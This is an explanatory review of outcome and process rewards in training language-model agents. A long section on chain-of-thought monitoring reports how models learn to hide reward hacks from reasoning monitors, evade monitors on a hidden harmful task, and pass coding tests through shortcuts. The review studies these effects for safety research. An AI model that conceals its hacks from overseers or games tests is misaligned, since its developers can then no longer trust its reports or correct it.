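Their theorem concerns a fixed dataset produced by an existing policy, here called the data policy. Each record lists the situations and actions in one attempt of H steps, with either a reward for every step (process data) or only the sum of those rewards (outcome data). To use outcome data, the learner splits the dataset in half. It uses least squares on the first half to find the step-reward function whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards on the second half with that function and runs any algorithm designed for process data.

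The data must cover what a new policy would do. Jia and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

C = the largest value, over all steps, situations and actions, of (chance that the new policy reaches the situation and takes the action) ÷ (chance that the data policy does)

Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two actions, and its choices do not affect the situations it meets later. If the data policy chooses at random and the new policy always picks the first action, C is 2. The same ratio for whole attempts is 2²⁰, because the random policy picks the first action 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Researchers had expected learning from totals to depend on this larger number.

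The theorem uses only C. It compares a policy's true expected total with the total that the filled-in rewards predict, and shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, and N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. To keep the bound on the error constant, the data must grow in proportion to C and to H³. Doubling the task's length therefore requires eight times as much data if C stays the same. If the bound had depended on whole attempts, the data required could have grown exponentially with the task's length.

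The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted function might overrate an early step by 0.5 and underrate a later one by 0.5, so that the total looks right. A new policy could then combine the overrated step with different later ones. The proof rules this out for well-covered situations:

1. Take a situation that the data policy often reaches, by route A or route B, and often leaves by route C or route D. The future depends only on the current situation, so the data contain all four combinations.
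2. The fit makes the total error small for each combination. If A's error were +0.5 and B's were 0, then C's would have to be −0.5 to cancel A's and 0 to match B's, which is impossible. So A and B must have nearly the same error, and C and D must have nearly its opposite.
3. Every well-covered situation therefore has a nearly fixed error up to that point. The error of a single step is close to the difference between the fixed values before and after it. Added along an attempt, these differences cancel and leave a total near zero.
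4. The argument fails in situations that the data policy rarely reaches. But the new policy reaches them at most C times as often, so they contribute little.

Jia and colleagues also studied step scores based on how often continuations from a step succeed. Suppose the first step of attempt X raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second lowers it to 0.6. In attempt Y, the first step leaves the chance at 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.8. If the reward for each step is the chance of success after it, X scores 1.5 and Y scores 1.3, although Y ends in the better position. If the reward is the change in that chance, X scores 0.1 and Y scores 0.3. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding exact changes preserves the best policy, while rewarding the chances can produce a policy that falls short of the best by a third of the maximum total. Outcome labels can therefore supply sound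 step scores, but the common practice of using the raw success rate as the reward is risky.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns how much data a learner needs in principle, not how well GRPO or any other algorithm uses that data. Jia and colleagues also treat two methods as equivalent if their data requirements differ by a power of H, the number of steps in an attempt. With 100 steps, H³ is a million. That figure comes from an upper bound and is not an estimate of the extra data actually needed, but it leaves room for step labels to save a great deal of data.

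Coverage is a particular problem for language models because a model's situation usually includes everything it has received and written so far, so routes A and B never lead to the same situation. When they discuss training on preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps in this setting essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. Step labels would not solve this, because the standard guarantees for process data depend on the same ratio. Knowing that outcome data and process data are about equally good is less reassuring when the guarantees for both are weak.

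Most agents collect new data as they learn, which the theorem does not cover. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They found an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if one well-chosen spread of data could cover everything that any policy might do. They also constructed a two-step problem in which a learner that sees only outcomes needs a number of attempts exponential in d, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With step rewards, the number grows only with d². This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which assumes that someone has already collected good data, because their learner must find the data itself.

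Finally, the theorem assumes that the total reward is the right target. It treats two attempts with the same total as equally good, even if one contains a nonsensical step, so it gives no reason to expect that training on outcomes will produce sound steps.

### When right answers stopped being enough

DeepSeek ran into this limit in mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that training on final answers had taken models from poor scores to near the maximum on competitions such as the AIME within a year. But these models still often wrote invalid proofs and approved proofs with obvious flaws. Training on final answers rewards right answers reached by faulty logic, and it fails on problems that ask for a proof, which may have no final answer to check.

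DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier to grade whole proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score, and its reward was higher the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

This reward had the same weakness as rewarding a solver for its answer. A verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek added a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by that grade, so it was rewarded for its reasons as well as its score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by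 the meta-verifier itself, and the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before.

The model that writes the proofs also assesses them. Its reward, provided that it follows the required format, is

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment scores well if it matches the verifier's grade and describes the faults accurately. A proof that the verifier grades 0 earns nothing if the self-assessment rates it perfect, but 0.24 if the self-assessment rates it a failure and correctly explains why. This encourages the model to find and repair its mistakes before it submits a proof.

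As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so DeepSeek kept retraining the verifier. To label each new proof, DeepSeek generated many analyses of it and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults they reported. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. With heavy computation at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts, rather than the verifier, graded these proofs.

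DeepSeek's verifier still gives one grade to the finished proof instead of scoring steps separately, and every part of the attempt shares the credit. But the proof is itself the result, so checking it requires examining each step of the argument. For this, DeepSeek accepted a trained scorer and the extra resources needed to retrain it, though it had rejected both for reasoning tasks in R1.

### Which tasks have a complete check

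Both sides nearly agree that outcome rewards suit tasks with a reliable and complete check of the result. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning on outcomes holds great promise for any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, and that other tasks remain an open problem. Stuhlmüller and Byun's examples, such as forecasts over several decades, are tasks without such a check. The two sides disagree about how many real tasks have one.

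The methods that developers published in 2026 suggest that many agent tasks do not have easily checked results. DeepSeek now uses rules and test cases only where results are easy to verify, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For other tasks, the policy also judges attempts against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its other abilities.

Two other developers supplement the outcome with signals about particular steps. *Forge*, an account of how the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M2.5 model, describes agent tasks in which one result depends on thousands of actions and the transcript can reach 200,000 tokens. Working out how much each action contributed to the result is then statistically unreliable, so MiniMax also penalises intermediate errors, such as faulty tool calls and mixed languages, and rewards finishing sooner. In *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026),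 which describes a model for scientific work, a verifier decides whether the agent solved the task, and a separate annotator penalises the specific message that contains a clear-cut error.

These penalties target recognisable mistakes, so they avoid much of the difficulty DeepSeek had in judging every step of a line of reasoning. Neither account compares the method with outcome rewards alone, so they are evidence of what developers think agents need, but not of how much the extra signals help.

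For research agents, the evidence for a result may also be unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that rewarding an answer for matching a stored copy of a web page can reinforce an outdated fact. If the record of the agent's actions is inaccurate, even a check against live sources can reward work that the agent never did.

Tests run automatically, which should make programming the easiest case for outcome rewards, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that tests capture only a small part of what a user wants. Language-model judges can consider more of it but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers cost too much for training at scale.

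Tests can also be wrong. The Qwen Team builds training tasks from programmers' changes to real software projects, and found that some tests covered functions unrelated to the instructions or required the program to reproduce a typo. A correct solution would fail such a test. Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to be faulty. Using a judge to filter out poor tasks improved training results on two of three software benchmarks and left the third about the same.

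Even a sound test checks only the finished code, so an agent can pass it by looking up the original programmers' solution. To make its outcome reward trustworthy, the Qwen Team had to inspect how the agent reached the outcome. *The Verification Horizon* reports that combining the task filter with monitoring of the agent's actions cut the share of benchmark tasks solved by such shortcuts from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

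## The case for leaving the model's reasoning unrewarded

Some researchers accept rewards for results, and perhaps for visible actions such as tool calls, but don't want training to reward or penalize the reasoning trace. An overseer who reads the trace may learn that an agent is cheating even when the result looks fine, and these researchers expect the trace to lose its value as evidence once training rewards it for looking good.

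OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes it as a "fragile opportunity".

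In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes a training method that follows this policy. During its reinforcement learning stage, the reward depends only on what the model does, not on its reasoning, to avoid teaching the model to trick whoever grades the reasoning.

### How a penalty on reasoning can teach silence

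Suppose a developer trains an agent to repair programs. The agent sometimes takes a shortcut that passes the tests without fixing the bug, and it usually mentions this in its trace. The developer has a monitor read the traces and cancels the reward of any attempt that mentions a shortcut. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The policy makes many attempts, which vary in what the agent does and in what it writes.
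2. An attempt that passes the tests keeps its reward if the agent really fixed the bug, or if it took a shortcut and did not mention it.
3. Both kinds of attempt have the same reward, so GRPO gives them the same advantage and makes both more probable.
4. The next round starts from a policy that admits to shortcuts less often. The developer can't tell from the scores whether the behaviour changed or only the text.

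Suppose 100 attempts include 10 real repairs, 18 shortcuts that the agent mentions and 2 that it does not. The penalty removes the reward from the 18 mentioned shortcuts, so silent shortcuts go from 2 of 30 rewarded attempts to 2 of 12. On a harder task with no real repairs, only silent shortcuts earn a reward under the penalty. GRPO reinforces such rare successes strongly, giving a single success in a group of eight an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 when half the group succeeds.

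If the model occasionally leaves out the admission by chance, training can reinforce the omission, even if the model never intended to deceive anyone. The effect should be weaker when the agent has to write out its reasoning to carry out the bad behaviour, as with a long plan, than when it takes a simple shortcut, which may need no written reasoning.

The argument predates reasoning models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay about chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors, traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later called training on such detectors "The Most Forbidden Technique".

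### Google's accident

Google measured the effect in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's analysis of the run, which appears in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026). The run was small, and no production model came out of it.

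During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% drop is in wording, and it overstates how much open hacking declined. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, every 100 hacks at the start (89 mentioned and 11 silent) would have become 126 at the end (80 mentioned and 46 silent). Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

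In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during grading, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Comparing two runs gives little indication of how large the effect would be elsewhere, and the 26% rise might have happened without the penalty. The model also still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so a monitor would have lost much, but not all, of its value.

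Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other developers have made the same mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, though OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, concluded that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about the incident. OpenAI still tries not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning, because it expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would degrade monitorability. Some accidental grading may therefore do no visible harm, but nobody has established how much is safe.

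*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how overseers might take an agent's bad behavior for an honest mistake because its reasoning trace is misleading. If the developer then uses the agent's traces to start training the next model, that model may inherit part of the problem. The article adds that Anthropic did not rely much on reading traces for the claims in its risk report, which limited the potential harm.

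Models may be bad at controlling what they write in their traces, which is one reason for optimism. OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to do so even when told that someone was monitoring them. But Cheng points out that Google's models control their reasoning better than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro did so particularly well. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. These tests also measure whether a model can alter its reasoning on request, while the pressure in Google's accident came from the reward.

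### Keeping a check out of training

A developer who never grades reasoning can still read it and refuse to release a model whose traces look bad. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises Matt MacDermott's argument that this differs in kind from grading the reasoning, even though both select for good-looking traces. MacDermott uses an invented example to show why.

Suppose 10 of every 100 ways of training a model produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to pass it without being aligned. If the developer trains all 100 models to pass the test, they all learn to pass, but still only about 10 are aligned. If the developer instead trains them without the test and then discards those that fail it, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so the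 chance that a remaining model is aligned is 50%.

The gain comes from keeping the test out of training. This assumes that a model could easily learn to pass the test without becoming aligned. If passing required alignment, training on the test would be better.

In the same essay, the researcher Bronson Schoen argues that a developer who trains only on behaviour can check for hidden problems by reading the reasoning behind it, but one who also trains on the reasoning has to examine the activity inside the network. Neel Nanda, who studies that internal activity, replies that there are many ways to examine it, and that training against one of them may leave others intact. However, Nanda was defending research on training with model internals, and he describes the chain of thought as easy to read and clearly useful.

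### Scoring a tool call and scoring the reason for it

This view still allows process rewards on actions, because the developer can check a log to see what an agent did. Suppose the repair agent writes that it will run the tests before submitting its change, and then calls the test program. The log records whether the program ran and what it returned. If the developer penalises submissions made without a test run, the agent has to run the tests to avoid the penalty, unless it can tamper with the log. If the developer instead rewards the sentence about running the tests, the agent can earn the reward without running them.

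The agent's stated reason for a tool call is even harder to check. The log can show that the agent opened a particular file, but not whether it did so for the reason it gave. A judge that is meant to reward good reasons will therefore reward the ones it finds convincing, whether or not they were the agent's actual reasons.

Scoring actions has a similar weakness, since an agent can run the tests and ignore the results. But the agent still ran the tests, and others can use the output. The developer has rewarded a real action, even if it didn't reflect the good judgment it was supposed to.

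To keep the two kinds of score separate, the developer also has to control what the judge is shown. If a language model reads the trace while scoring tool calls, it may give a poor call a higher score because the explanation is persuasive, which rewards the explanation. The gene-disease agent's process reward avoids this because it uses no text from the trace.

Applied strictly, this view rules out several methods already in use. The process reward models built for mathematics score written reasoning, as did DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language. A penalty on the length of the reasoning also scores the trace, even though no judge reads it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model with such a penalty. Another model rated its traces from 0 to 4 for whether they contained all the reasoning behind the answer and whether a person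 could follow them. After 200 training steps, the average rating on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Giving up length penalties would avoid this loss but make the agent more expensive to run.

Training still affects reasoning that isn't scored, since GRPO reinforces the traces of successful attempts. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only a model's outputs made its reasoning less open, even on new tasks. Experiments have also found misleading traces in models whose reasoning nobody had rewarded. Hobbhahn's method includes an earlier stage of supervised training that, as Hobbhahn acknowledges, puts some pressure on the reasoning. In practice, the policy is therefore to keep direct pressure on the trace low, and especially to avoid scoring it during reinforcement learning.

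### When training on reasoning might be acceptable

Nanda points out that all training rewards some approximation of what developers want, and sees no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for a model's internals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* builds on this argument and supports some training on reasoning under certain conditions.

According to the essay, rewarding a trace for being easy to read is safer than penalising it for revealing a hack. An agent can usually write clearly without giving up any reward for the task, but if it earns reward by cheating, a penalty for admitting it encourages the agent to leave out the admission.

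Another is that the monitors should be strong and varied enough to make honest behaviour easier to learn than evasion. The essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to carry out a hidden harmful task. When training used only one monitor, on either the output or the reasoning, the model learned to use its reasoning to evade that monitor. When training used both, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed undetected. The research organisation FAR studied lie detectors that read a model's internal activity. Models trained against a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies lied more than 85% of the time, while those trained against one that caught more than about 80% lied less than 25% of the time. These detectors did not read reasoning traces, so the thresholds may not apply to monitors that do.

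The essay also recommends keeping some checks for evaluation only and responding to detected misbehaviour with something more specific than a penalty. For example, a developer can fix the task that allowed the shortcut, or draw a general principle from the incident and train the model on it. Discarding the attempts that a monitor flags helps less, because the model still trains on the ones the monitor misses.

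Anwar and colleagues take a different approach and reward traces for being informative. They set three requirements: training should improve even the least monitorable traces, preserve the model's abilities without changing its behaviour arbitrarily, and not make the model better at manipulating its reasoning. For each task, the policy produces a group of traces and outputs. The reward for a trace is

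(1 / length of output) × log(probability of the output given its own trace ÷ average probability of that output across all the traces in the group)

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average over the four traces is 0.275, and the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.275 is about 1.07. If the output were equally probable after every trace, the logarithm would be 0, because reading the trace would not help predict the output.

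The reward doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is good or on a monitor's verdict, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. Anwar and colleagues cap the reward for traces that are already informative, which concentrates training on the rest. They also limit how far training can change which outputs follow a given trace. Without that limit, the policy could raise its reward by developing a private code that predicts its outputs but means nothing to a reader.

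They tried this on a coding model that had learned to conceal its hacks during earlier training against a monitor. A monitor went from catching 1.4% of hacks to catching 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Hacking fell from 86.3% to 26.6% of attempts, and genuine solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Undetected hacks therefore fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Longer traces do not explain the improvement, since a model rewarded only for writing more produced traces of about the same length, and only 3.9% of its hacks were detected.

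Anwar and colleagues used held-back tests that distinguished hacks from real solutions, so they could tell that the behaviour, and not only the text, had improved. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee their third requirement, and that they do not yet know how well the gains hold up under further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Extending the method to agents that work over many steps would take more computation, because the trainer would have to sample and score many alternative continuations.

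## Whether process rewards make agents more accurate

In most direct comparisons, training with step scores produces more accurate models than training on results alone. The reported gains for agents run from about 1 to 27 percentage points. But the models are small, and in several comparisons the training with step scores also used information that the training on results alone did not.

### What a single final score leaves out

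When GRPO uses only an outcome reward, it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes this as crude but workable for shorter attempts and increasingly uninformative for agents, which take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and fails, training discourages the mistake and the dozens of sound actions after it equally.

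Such errors tend to average out over many attempts, but the policy can go wrong before that happens. Zhang describes RAGEN, a study in which agents trained with GRPO fell into an "echo trap", repeatedly calling the same tool with the same parameters because the noisy training signal did not separate useful exploration from repetition.

One remedy keeps the outcome reward and adds a separate term for each step. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), the advantage of step t in attempt i is

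A(i, t) = A_outcome(i) + α × A_process(i, t)

A_outcome is the ordinary GRPO advantage. A_process compares the step's score with the scores of all the steps in the group, and α sets its weight. Suppose a failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −1, and three of its steps have process advantages of +1.2, +0.4 and −1.5. With α at 0.5, the totals are −0.4, −0.8 and −1.75, so training discourages all three steps, the last most strongly. With α at 1, the total for the first step is +0.2, so training encourages it even though the attempt failed.

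The formula also provides a signal when every attempt in a group fails or every attempt succeeds, because it still includes the step scores. In these cases, α still limits the step scores' influence, whereas the weight w inside a single total reward does not.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a data-analysis agent trained with step scores was more accurate than one trained on an outcome reward alone. The agent trained with step scores scored 78.73% and 64.84% on two sets of data-analysis questions. Under the outcome reward alone, the agent's reward stopped rising after 200 training steps. Its entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are, had fallen to about 0.12. A policy with little variety makes similar attempts, so more groups of attempts are likely to have identical outcomes and give no training signal. With step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18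 and the reward kept rising.

### Whether a step score measures credit

To measure an action's credit exactly, a researcher would restore the situation just before it and let the agent finish the task, once with that action and once with an alternative, restoring the same situation before each run. The credit is the average difference in reward over many such pairs. Zhang proves that this estimate is unbiased if the restoration is complete and both runs continue under the same conditions. Feeding the earlier text back to a model is not enough to restore the situation, because the text may leave out part of the environment's state.

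Without such reruns, it may be impossible to tell from a log even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses tool A in half its attempts and tool B in the other half, chooses between them based on something the log does not record, and always succeeds. Tool A might have worked in every attempt and B only in those where the agent used it, in which case A's average success rate would be 50 percentage points higher. Or the reverse might be true, and B's would be higher by the same amount. The logs would be identical in both cases, so no judge could tell from them which tool deserves more credit.

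Zhang therefore treats scores from judges and process reward models as predictions of credit, unless someone has checked them against reruns or another suitable measure. These predictions can still improve training, but researchers have to test by experiment whether they do.

### The experiment that made step labels popular

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, tested whether step labels produce better reward models than outcome labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human labels for the steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH collection.

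Lightman and colleagues had a fixed model write many solutions to each problem. A reward model then picked one, and a program checked that solution's final answer. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results do not show what happens when a policy learns from step scores.

The process reward model (PRM) scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a ten-step solution with a probability of 0.95 at every step would score about 0.60. A PRM built on GPT-4 chose correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It did better than both an outcome reward model (ORM) and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM chose a right answer 72.9% of the time,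 compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the majority vote.

The ORM's training set was about ten times as large as the PRM's, but the PRM's contained many wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had scored highly. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. One set of models was trained on its labels for individual steps, another on its labels for whole solutions, and a third on a check of the final answer.

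When these models chose among 500 solutions, those trained on step verdicts did best at every training set size. Training on the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions also worked better than training on final-answer checks, because the PRM could reject right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The benefit therefore came partly from more accurate labels and partly from locating the first mistake.

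Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding steps made little difference to accuracy on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used a more capable model, far more human feedback and harder problems, any of which might explain why their result differed.

A scorer that is good at choosing answers is not necessarily good for training. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared the two uses on medical questions, where each used 16 samples per question. For a model with 4 billion parameters, training on a process reward gave an average accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 68.5% for the best method of choosing among answers. An 8-billion-parameter model also did better with training. At 1.7 billion parameters, choosing did better, with 63.3% compared with 61.4% for training. A weak model may occasionally write a good answer that a scorer can pick out, but be unable to learn to write them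 regularly.

### Training a very small model on school mathematics

*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a July 2026 study, tested the reward directly in training. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the GSM8K word problems. Every run used the same training problems and settings, with five attempts per problem.

The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in GSM8K's worked solution, with a penalty if the model's solution was more than 1.5 times as long as the worked one. The outcome reward was the usual right-or-wrong score, and three other runs combined the two rewards. The table also gives the share of traces free of contradictions, invalid moves and unsupported jumps. The study measured this share on 45 questions and for only some of the models.

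| Weight on the process reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test questions | Structurally valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% | not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.40% | not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.10% | 60% |
| 1 (process only) | 63.73% | 22% |

The ten-point gap between the two pure rewards is too large to come from the choice of test questions, which would typically move each score by only about 1.4 points. But each score comes from one training run, and a second run could differ by more than 1.4 points. Although the runs had equal computing budgets, the process reward drew on full worked solutions, while the outcome reward used only their final answers. The last calculation in a worked solution usually gives the answer, so even the process-only reward gave some credit for a correct answer.

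The process-only model was the most accurate but wrote the least valid traces, which contradicts the study's abstract, where process-only training is credited with more valid steps. Its solutions were long and sometimes repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation. The percentages are rough because they come from 45 questions, but they give no reason to think that the gain in accuracy came from sounder reasoning.

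The pattern in the table, in which more weight on the steps generally helps, also doesn't hold for other models. *SCRIBE* (2026) tested four step-reward weights on a 4-billion-parameter model that uses tools. A weight of 0.3 worked best, with 63.3% accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition, and 0.7 worked worst, with 33.4%. *PRPO* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained only on a process reward model's scores ended up writing short, meaningless strings. Matching calculations against a worked solution gives a much more reliable signal than a trained model's scores, but most agent tasks have no worked solution.

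### Search agents

ReasonRAG and Search-R1 both answer questions by searching a collection of documents, and both started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Search-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for its final answers, while ReasonRAG learned from scores for each step, whether writing a query, extracting evidence or giving an answer. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* reports that, across five sets of questions, ReasonRAG's answers exactly matched the correct ones 34.4% of the time, compared with 32.8% for Search-R1. ReasonRAG trained on about 5,000 questions and Search-R1 on 90,000.

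To produce ReasonRAG's training data, GPT-4o explored a tree of possible next steps for each question. The score of a step was

average over continuations of (correctness of the answer × α^number of steps)

where α is at most 1. If α were 0.9, a continuation that reached the right answer in three steps would count for 0.73, and one that took five would count for 0.59. This favours steps that lead to correct answers quickly.

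The 7-billion-parameter model then learned from about 13,000 pairs of better and worse next steps through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better step more probable relative to the worse one. The model does not run new searches during this training, so comparing this step-based method with reinforcement learning on outcomes changes the algorithm as well as the reward. ReasonRAG also had help from GPT-4o.

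Comparing better steps with worse ones evidently contributed to the gain, which imitating GPT-4o does not explain by itself. When the 7-billion-parameter model learned only to copy the preferred steps, it averaged 23.9%, barely above the 22.0% it scored before training.

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* also trained the same agent on outcomes with fewer questions. With 5,000, it averaged 21.3%, slightly below the untrained model and 13 points below the agent trained on step preferences with the same number of questions. With 10,000, it reached 32.0%, within 2.5 points of that agent. This is better evidence that step scores help an agent learn more from a limited number of questions than that they raise the accuracy it can eventually reach.

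A cleaner comparison comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*. Their method, Principle Process Reward (PPR), uses reinforcement learning with PPO, and they re-ran the competing methods in the same experimental settings. A judge with 8 billion parameters scores each search step from 0 to 1 against written principles such as correctness and relevance. The reward for the step is then

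step reward = judge's score + outcome − 1

A step scored 0.8 earns +0.8 in a successful attempt, where the outcome is 1, and −0.2 in a failed one. A poor step scored 0.2 earns +0.2 in a successful attempt and −0.8 in a failed one. The steps of a failed attempt can therefore never earn a positive reward, however highly the judge scores them.

With a 3-billion-parameter policy, PPR averaged 37.5% across seven question sets, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the averages were 40.0% and 37.6%. Xu and colleagues put the relative gain over the best outcome-only method at 15% for the smaller policy and 5% for the larger one. The policies had comparable data, but PPR also needed computing power to run its judge, which was trained on examples filtered by GPT-5 and human reviewers.

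Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the judge and on how its scores entered the reward. With judges not specially trained for the job, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 32.6% to 34.9%, worse than with outcome rewards alone. For the 3-billion-parameter agent, one of these judges led to worse results than outcome rewards alone, and two led to slightly better ones.

The specially trained judge was only slightly better at recognising correct steps than the model it started from. It was right on 61.3% of test cases, compared with 59.0%. But it almost always returned a score in the required format, while general-purpose models failed to do so in 10% to 30% of cases. Xu and colleagues blame such failures for persistently low rewards and, eventually, collapsed training runs.

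They also tested the formula for combining the rewards on three of the question sets, using the smaller policy. The policy averaged 49.1% with the formula, but only 38.4% with the same judge's scores and no adjustment. Search-R1, which doesn't use step scores, averaged 42.9% on those sets, so adding the scores without the adjustment gave lower accuracy than leaving them out.

PPR is a weak test of credit assignment over long tasks. In the run that Xu and colleagues examined, the agent ended up making a single search per question, which left few steps to divide the credit among.

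### Systems of several agents

When several agents share a task, credit has to go to the right agent as well as the right step. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) assigns credit with a "coach", a Gemini model that rates every action from 0 to 10. If one agent fails because the agent before it didn't save a file it should have, the coach can use the error message to give the low score to the earlier agent.

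They trained teams of three agents with a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE++, which compares each action with all the others in the training batch. They did not use GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem, because each agent's input depends on what the previous agent wrote, so those attempts do not start from the same point.

On the 2025 AIME, a team of 4-billion-parameter agents improved from 49.2% to 66.7%, and a team of 1.5-billion-parameter agents improved from 24.2% to 29.2%. On AMC problems, which are slightly easier, the gains were 7.8 and 17.2 points. On data-science tasks, the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter team rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, then fell to 58.3% with further training.

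The experiment compared each team with its untrained version and trained none on outcomes alone. It therefore shows that per-action scores can train a team of agents, but not that they work better than a final score. Zhang also warns against concluding from these numbers that scoring every action is generally better.

The gains are also uncertain. Li and colleagues ran each training setup once and reported the best checkpoint, and their tests contained only 30 AIME problems, 32 AMC problems and 6 data-science tasks. On the AIME problems, a gain of five percentage points is one and a half problems. The agents also had a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response, and the 4-billion-parameter agents learned to write shorter responses, so some of their improvement may have come from finishing before the cut-off.

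### Dividing up the credit for a result

In August 2026, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, published a method that comes closer to testing credit assignment by itself. TASPO, as they call it, leaves the average credit of each attempt unchanged and only shifts it between turns:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task, and GRPO computes their advantages from the outcomes.
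2. A separate language model reads the successful attempts and extracts guidance, such as which action has to come before another. It then checks which parts of that guidance apply to each of the other attempts.
3. The policy recalculates the probability of every action it took, with and without the guidance in view. An action that becomes more probable has more support.
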